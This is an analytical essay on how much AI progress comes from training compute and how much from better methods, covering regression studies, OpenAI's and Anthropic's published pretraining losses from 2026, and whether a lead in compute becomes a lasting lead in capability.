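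Switching to transformers helped as much as using 9.6x the compute (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress in methods. The formula behind this estimate assumes that the switch lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it can't be used to test whether the transformer's advantage grows as steeply as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by nearly that much. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models with similar losses, they found that the required compute halved only every 12 to 17 months. At that pace, efficiency would improve roughly 90x to 600x over nine years.

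### Labs with more compute may also have better methods

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. If we ignore the size term and the irreducible loss, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − b ln D − q(Y − Y₀) − b s,

where s measures how much better a lab's methods are than the average for that year. The historical records don't contain s, so the regression leaves it out.

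If the labs with the largest training runs also have the best methods, perhaps because they can afford more researchers and experiments, the regression attributes some of the benefit of those methods to scale. The fitted b is then too high, and the estimate of progress in methods, which depends on q/b, is too low.

The bias can also go the other way. A lab with much better methods may be able to beat its rivals with a modest training run, so it has less reason to scale up. In that case b is too low and the estimate of progress is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between scale and quality was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

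Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger, but has one piece of evidence that progress is overstated. Controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods, give a b of about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 from the historical records. This suggests, as a first approximation, that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as about an order of magnitude. Applying this correction to the growth rate would reduce the total gain over nine years from 22,000x to about 3x.

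That correction is probably too large, because the transformer alone was worth more than 3x even in small controlled experiments. Part of the difference in b also arises because Ho and colleagues mostly left out the irreducible loss. This omission lowers b and q together, so it affects their ratio less. Kaplan and colleagues left it out too, and found an exponent of 0.095 for training text in experiments with no differences between labs.

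In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study concedes that the assumption of equal methods is clearly false and calls Whitfill's objection a potentially devastating rebuttal.

### Measuring compute within one model family

One way to avoid this bias is to compare models of different sizes that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used the formula

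capability = k ln C + v,

where k is the benefit of compute and v is the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k separately within three families of Meta's models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models in each family differ in compute but share their methods and data.

The average k was 0.168, and among the leading models v rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimates from the three families were 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1x to 50x.

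These numbers also give a rough split of progress between compute and better methods. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it added 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability a year, while better methods added 0.30. Together, that is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models actually improved. Compute's share would be about half. With the values from Llama 3.1 it would be about a third, and with those from Llama 2 slightly more than half.

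### The regression on 809 models

The study that gives compute the largest role is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The regression is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε,

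where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps the formula from predicting scores above 100%. The coefficient β measures the benefit of compute, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms measure how much better a model did than its compute alone would predict.

| Term | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β log₁₀ C | Training compute | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
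| δ | Progress shared by all developers since the first period | 7.5x by the last period |
| ν | A developer's lasting advantage over small developers | 2.3x to 61x for the ten named developers |
| ε | Everything particular to one model | 41x between the 90th and 10th percentiles |

An increase of 0.79 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Mertens and colleagues convert the other terms into compute by dividing each by β and raising 10 to the result. Shared progress added 0.692 to the log-odds, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from the last period, which began in July 2024.

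The 61x difference is between Microsoft and Nvidia, the two most efficient developers in the regression, and a group of small developers. Among the ten named developers, the largest difference is about 27x, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lie between 9x and 13x, but their standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so the data provide little evidence about the labs that matter most at the frontier.

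Some of these advantages also come from compute that the regression doesn't count. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. When a larger model writes the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. A lab can therefore appear very efficient while depending on someone's large training run.

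The 41x spread is among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and date. It corresponds to the difference between a score of 40% and one of 70%. Specialization, fine-tuning and any errors in the compute estimates can all contribute to it. The spread also includes improvements that one developer made during the period, because ν is fixed for each developer.

Including a term for each developer partly addresses Whitfill's objection, because lasting differences between the named labs no longer distort β. But a lab may still give more compute to the models that did best in its small experiments, which would make compute look more useful than it is.

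### Two different shares for compute

Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer and time period together explain about a fifth of that variation, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

The 32% is about why some models score higher than others. Many of the models are similar in size, and some are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so much of the variation in scores has little to do with compute.

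The 80–90% figure comes from adding up the terms for one model at a time. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both shares with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to 62% and 84%.

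The change between the two models doesn't depend on a starting point:

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

By this count, compute alone explains more than the whole improvement. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its estimated compute, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. It could also result from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

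### Checking the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues estimate that training took 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about 5,000x. The Llama 2 figure is sound, since Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 10^23.9.

The second is much less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the numbers. Mertens and colleagues took their estimates for large closed models from Alan D. Thompson's *Models Table*, which lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. When a training set is undisclosed, Thompson bases his token estimate on the estimated number of parameters and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. An error in the parameter estimate therefore carries over into the token estimate, and 6ND multiplies the two.

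Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30% utilization the training run would have used between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at peak speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would have delivered only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the regression's figure for GPT-4.5. Transformer estimated that a hypothetical GPT-5 that continued the old growth in model size would take 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still only a quarter of that figure.

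The table shows how much of the rise in log-odds compute would explain with each estimate, if β stays at 0.79.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the rise explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 5,000x | 115% |
| Chips and time, upper end | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 540x | 85% |
| Chips and time, lower end | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 120x | 64% |
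| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80x | 59% |

The last estimate comes from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's performance. The estimates from chips and time are more useful, and they suggest that compute grew by a factor in the hundreds. With that much growth, compute would still explain most of the improvement. These shares are approximate, since better compute figures for the closed models would also change β.

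Because the closed-model figures were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The last frontier model was then DeepSeek-V3, and compute still made the largest contribution, at 1.5 of the 1.8 points of log-odds between the two scores. But the study overestimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Its figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what 6ND gives with the model's total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so the calculation should use only its 37 billion active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 20 times lower.

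With that correction, compute grew only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 and would explain about a quarter of the improvement. The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be why it has the lowest estimate of the ten named developers. So the check is weaker evidence for compute's dominance than it seems, and the case for that dominance depends mainly on GPT-4.5.

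### The choice of models, benchmark and period

Compute's share of the progress also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period of this dataset, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times that of Llama 2 70B. Based on the estimates from chips and time, compute grew by a factor of only about 4 to 20 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4 on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. With their average k, this increase in compute would explain between half and all of the difference.

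A comparison of two models can also mislead because both may be unusual for their size. The regression uses many more models, but its results change with the sample. The coefficient for compute is 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models and 1.10 among the smaller half. Compute may help less at large scale on this test, or overestimates for the largest models may have flattened the curve. Using the coefficients for the larger models raises the estimate of shared progress from 7.5x to about 50x.

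MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions, so it covers only part of what models can do. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute's share at the frontier was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress (11x) and the spread between models of the same developer (186x) were both larger than on MMLU-Pro. Better methods therefore seem to have mattered somewhat more for mathematics, perhaps because some developers concentrated on it.

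The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, they found that frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

The view that 80–90% of progress comes from larger training runs doesn't fit the two and a half years after GPT-4 well. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Its article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute because OpenAI had improved its post-training. The article predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since said, according to Axios, that the run for GPT-6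 Astra was its largest so far.

### Why compute's share is so high

Compute can have a dominant share simply because it grew much more than anything else. On a logarithmic scale, its share of the growth in effective compute is

log G / (log G + log m),

where G is the growth in training compute and m is the gain from better methods. The table keeps m at 7.5, the shared progress in the 2026 study, and changes only the growth in compute.

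| Growth in training compute | Gain from better methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5x | 0% |
| 10x | 7.5x | 53% |
| 100x | 7.5x | 70% |
| 5,000x | 7.5x | 81% |

The methods are equally good in every row, since a lab without them would always need 7.5 times as much compute. The share of variation across models that compute explains also depends on how much compute varies. It can be large partly because the 95th percentile of compute among the 809 models is 1,321 times the 5th.

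The split also treats compute and methods as separate, although some methods are valuable because they make additional compute useful. Ho and colleagues note that the transformer may have made large amounts of compute easier to use. If so, the regression counts some of the transformer's benefit as a gain from scale. Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute became more useful over time. The coefficient on compute rose by about 25% from the first period to the last, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the rise was real.

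Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without access to rapidly growing compute is likely to fall behind at the frontier. The shares alone don't establish this, because they describe progress over time, while competition depends on differences between labs at the same date. When the regression is used to compare two labs, shared progress cancels out, leaving the ratio of their compute and the ratio of their efficiency. The largest difference in efficiency among the ten named developers, about 27x, would more than make up for a tenfold gap in compute but not for a hundredfold one. The 27x figure is probably too high, because the regression overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute and leaves out the compute of models that generated training text for other models.

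## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records show

Studies of past progress had to judge closed models by their benchmark scores because the leading labs kept their pretraining losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he wanted labs to have a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve.

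OpenAI's loss fell slowly for three years and then quickly in 2026. If more compute caused the faster drop, the record supports the view that scale matters most. If a better training recipe caused it, one lab found very large efficiency gains within a year, and a small lab might be able to do the same.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI didn't name that last model, according to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026). GPT-4's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the unnamed 2026 model's loss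 corresponds to about 2.1. These losses aren't comparable with the Chinchilla losses of around 1.9, which come from different text and a different tokenizer.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which fell in February 2026. Loss dropped by about 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

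The factor of seven is uncertain because the steep line covers less than a year and only a few models. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The slow decline in loss was also uneven. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between the two, did about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

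### What an unchanged recipe would predict

If the training recipe stays the same and compute grows at a steady rate, a power law predicts that the loss falls by less each year. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and the scaling exponent is 0.154, the reducible loss shrinks by 22% a year. If the irreducible loss E is 0.5 and the total loss starts at 0.91, the loss falls by 0.090 in the first year, 0.070 in the second and 0.055 in the third.

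The fall in OpenAI's loss, by contrast, accelerated. With the same E, a fall of 0.022 from 0.91 takes 1.4 times as much compute, while a fall of 0.156 takes 22 times as much. Such an acceleration needs a jump in compute, a better training recipe, or both.

To see how large the combined change was, divide the compute that the old recipe would need for a loss of 0.76 by the compute it would need for 0.91:

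C₂/C₁ = ((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/0.154)

The answer depends mostly on E, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this set of code. The third column of the table compares the answer with a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's compute grew. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, based on its number of chips, was 5.2 × 10²⁶, with a range of 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶. If the model with a loss of 0.76 came from a run of that size, compute grew about 25-fold, and the rest has to come from a better recipe.

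| Irreducible loss E | Compute the old recipe would need, relative to GPT-4 | Recipe's multiplier if compute grew 25-fold (range for 8-fold to 43-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | 0.1 (0.1–0.4) |
| 0.5 | 19x | 0.8 (0.4–2.4) |
| 0.6 | 73x | 3 (1.7–9) |
| 0.65 | 267x | 11 (6–33) |

The same two losses could therefore reflect no gain from the recipe since GPT-4 or a gain of ten times or more. If the compute estimate is about right, E is probably not far below 0.5, because a multiplier below one would mean that OpenAI's recipe had become worse, which is hard to believe. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower. The last three rows of the table all remain possible.

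Other, smaller uncertainties also change the estimate. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, it falls from 73x to 41x. The loss of 0.76 is rounded, and if E is 0.6, the required compute is 90x for a true loss of 0.755 and 60x for a true loss of 0.765.

The calculation can also understate how much the recipe improved, because developers often train on more text than is compute-optimal. Patel and Han say frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model trained at 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 5.4 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model to reach the same loss. If OpenAI overtrained its 2026 models much more than GPT-4, improvements to the recipe also had to offset that inefficiency.

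### Delayed scaling

The least surprising explanation is that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

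On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used a large stock of chips that it had left idle or assigned to other work during earlier runs. gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates say the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few increasingly large runs, perhaps overlapping. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened.

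The flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fits this explanation well, as do Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew little in the years after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was larger than the models just before and after it and had a lower loss, so OpenAI could evidently lower the loss through scale before 2026. But it went back to smaller training runs for GPT-5.

The acceleration looks much smaller when averaged over the whole period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the two models are three and a half years apart. On that assumption, effective compute grew by an average of 2.3x a year if E is 0.5, and 3.4x if E is 0.6. Frontier training compute alone grew 5x a year over a similar period. The whole fall in loss requires effective compute to have grown faster than 5x a year only if E is about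 0.65 or higher.

The amount attributed to accumulated research is also plausible. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, better data and model recipes together were worth about 44x over six years. At a constant rate, that is about 3.5x over two years, close to the 3x needed from the recipe in the table if E is 0.6. The comparison is rough because their tests used public recipes and compared benchmark scores instead of losses.

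If gw is right, the rapid fall is mostly a one-time event. OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research and spare chips, even if its compute keeps growing at the usual rate.

### Help from AI in research

The other possibility is that AI agents have made OpenAI's researchers better at finding efficient recipes. In that case, the compute multiplier would keep growing from one model to the next, and it would grow faster as the agents improved.

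This view has some support, though none of it is quantitative. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent can train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best. Better data helped more than model changes in Patel and Han's tests, so automating this work could matter a lot.

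But Pachocki's own forecast suggests that most of AI's effect is still to come. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes this as a burst of discoveries to which AI itself would contribute. If AI had already caused most of the 2026 fall in loss, it would be odd to place the avalanche in the following year. The forecast is consistent with smaller contributions from AI in 2026.

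Many people also credited coding agents with an earlier speed-up, when Anthropic's models began improving faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, improving about twice as fast once the company introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both, with the effect reaching Anthropic a year later. That explanation can't account for OpenAI's falling pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, but it shows how easily people can mistake a delayed change at one lab for a new source of progress.

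### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record is a useful comparison because Anthropic also uses AI agents heavily but did not go through the same pause. Loss falls over time on both companies' charts. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

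This favors delayed scaling as the main reason for OpenAI's sharp break. A lab that had never stopped improving its pretraining would have had less to catch up on. Help from AI should have appeared at both companies, and it may explain some of the weaker acceleration at Anthropic. A larger cluster or an unusually good batch of human ideas could explain that acceleration equally well.

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so comparing their curves can't show which company has the better pretrained model or which needed less compute to reach the same quality. One company's loss could be lower because its test text was more predictable.

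### A possible measurement artifact

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of how the company measured loss. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that Ord objects because the test text is code and recent models focus more on code in training. A lab that replaced some of its web text with code would lower its loss on this test even if its models became no better at predicting other text. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data. If Ord is right, OpenAI's losses on ordinary prose should show a much smaller break in 2026, or none.

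Ivanov's own test suggests that the choice of text matters little. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the base model's loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly and worked about equally well in a formula that predicts a model's capability from its loss and release date. This supports using loss on code as a measure, but the test involved other developers' models, and OpenAI may have changed its training mix more sharply than those developers did.

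Mowshowitz raises another concern about the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. Tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. If they were 3% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.937 instead of 0.91 unless OpenAI corrected for the change. That difference is larger than a year's decline at METR's earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden real progress before 2026 and exaggerated the break. It can't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

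OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because every model was tested on the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage shifts all of their losses in the same direction. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but doubts it.

The strongest evidence that the break is an artifact may be that, according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows one in early 2026. In a December 5 note, METR researchers offered a hypothesis that doesn't require any error in the losses. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in the base model's loss. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from this skill before 2026 and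 more from pretraining afterward, capability could have risen steadily throughout.

### The data that would decide

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If all 13 models lay near one curve, scale would explain nearly all of the improvement. If the 2026 models lay well below a curve through the older ones, the recipe must have improved, and their horizontal distance from that curve would give the recipe's compute multiplier. Correcting for overtraining would also require each model's number of parameters and training tokens.

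*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a lab could make the comparison more precise. In its example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods indicates that they would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. The lab then trains a smaller version of the 2026 model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at the older scale. The difference between the two factors comes from methods that help more as compute grows.

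Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure their progress every few months and calls on them to publish the data. The most informative figures from OpenAI would be the multipliers of its successive 2026 models, measured at the same compute. A single jump around Spud, followed by slower gains, would fit gw's account. If the multipliers kept growing faster through the autumn, it would be more likely that AI had helped, though outsiders would still need to know which improvements the agents had found.

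## Whether a lead in pretraining compute becomes a lead in capability

A lab with far more pretraining compute than its rivals will normally have a lower loss, but not necessarily an equal lead in capability. Its lead in capability also depends on how much the difference in loss matters for the task, what each lab does after pretraining, and how quickly the others can copy the results. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's loss fell much faster without a matching jump on the main capability indexes.

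### Why the lead in loss eventually shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to compute will bring large and small developers closer together. Their "meek" developer spends the same amount on training every year, while the frontier developer's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. With the Chinchilla law, the difference between their losses after t years is

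K[(hr)^t C₀]^(-g) − K[(hrs)^t C₀]^(-g),

where h = 1.4 is the yearly growth in operations per dollar, r = 2.8 is the yearly gain from better methods, and s = 3.57 is the yearly growth in the frontier developer's spending. K is 1,070 and g is 0.155. The irreducible loss cancels out because both developers have the same one. Each starts with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP (C₀).

| Years from the start | Frontier spending as a multiple of meek spending | Meek reducible loss | Frontier reducible loss | Gap |
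|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

After ten years, the meek developer's loss is only 0.102 above the floor, so no budget could buy a bigger lead than that. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time when it is largest:

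t = ln(ln(hrs)/ln(hr)) / (g ln s) ≈ 3.3 years.

This formula doesn't include the starting budget. For a developer that keeps spending what a leading 7-billion-parameter model cost in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to be largest around 2027.

If two labs' compute budgets grow at a constant ratio, the gap between their pretraining losses shrinks from the start. With the published Chinchilla constants, a lab with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss 0.112 nats per token higher than a lab with 10²⁶. Once both have 100 times as much compute, the difference is 0.055.

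The delay between the two developers grows, however. After ten years, the meek developer has the effective compute that the frontier developer had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind, up from 2.4 years at the five-year mark. A buyer who wants this year's best model wouldn't see any convergence.

When the gap peaks also depends on how much the meek developer gains from shared methods. The 2.8x figure comes from Ho and colleagues' historical regression, which Whitfill criticized. If methods didn't improve at all and only chips became cheaper, the gap would peak after about eight years instead of three, at 0.44 instead of 0.20.

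The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed considerably. When they grouped models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

### Measures on which the lead persists

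*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), from the same MIT group, proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. The gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without one, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming reasonably regular growth.

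To see why, suppose the frontier developer's effective compute is b^t C₀ and the meek developer's is a^t C₀, with b larger than a.

- If capability is proportional to log C, the gap is proportional to t(log b − log a), which grows every year.
- If capability is proportional to log log C, the gap approaches a constant, log(log b/log a).
- If capability grows more slowly still, the gap approaches zero.

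General capability indexes are roughly linear in log C, so they belong to the first case. A percentage score on a fixed benchmark eventually reaches its ceiling, even if the underlying capability keeps growing.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is another measure without a maximum. Suppose each step of a task fails with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task. The longest task a model completes with probability q then has about −ln(q)/ε steps. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the longest task the model completes with 50% probability grows from 69 steps to 693. On a fixed ten-step task, the success rate rises only from 90% to 99%.

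Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that the meek developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants give the following figures.

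| | March 2025 | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier time horizon | 1.1 hours | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Meek time horizon | 22 minutes | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Frontier success on one-hour tasks | 51% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Meek success on one-hour tasks | 30% | 69% | 97% |

These are stylized calculations, not forecasts. They show that the gap in success on one-hour tasks could nearly disappear while the gap in task length grew enormously. Even on one-hour tasks, where the gap eventually narrows, the meek developer is further behind in 2028 than in 2025.

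If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, halving them takes about 90 times the compute. By the same reasoning as before, a model with 100 times the compute could then complete tasks roughly twice as long. The trend behind the table implies tasks about nine times as long, but that is probably too high for pretraining alone because the trend also includes gains from reinforcement learning.

The measure that matters depends on how the model is used. A chess engine on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine has little extra value for someone who only wants to beat people. Similarly, a fraudster may only need a model that can write convincing phishing emails. But each further improvement helps with longer tasks and in contests against other models, and if a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead can win it. The claim about small labs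 concerns who has the best model at a given date, so the measures without a maximum are more relevant to it.

Recent data on one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no convergence between open-weight models and the frontier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly come from labs with less compute than the leaders. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models have gained 13.3 points a year on the index, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Epoch AI has published trends of 14 and 16.6 points a year for the whole frontier. The gap is therefore either stable or growing by about three points a year.

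### How post-training changes the comparison

A lab can also raise a model's capability without lowering its pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, and training increases the probability of the choices that led to success. OpenAI first used this method at scale to train reasoning models.

In the December 2026 response to OpenAI, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the figures.

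| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining compute than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some also comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

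Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that new reasoning methods let a lab match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab that spends $2 million on post-training could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate because it had little data and the saving varies by benchmark. If it is about right, reasoning methods saved more compute than nearly any single change to pretraining except the switch to transformers. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could have matched the rival by adopting these methods, provided that the rival didn't adopt them too.

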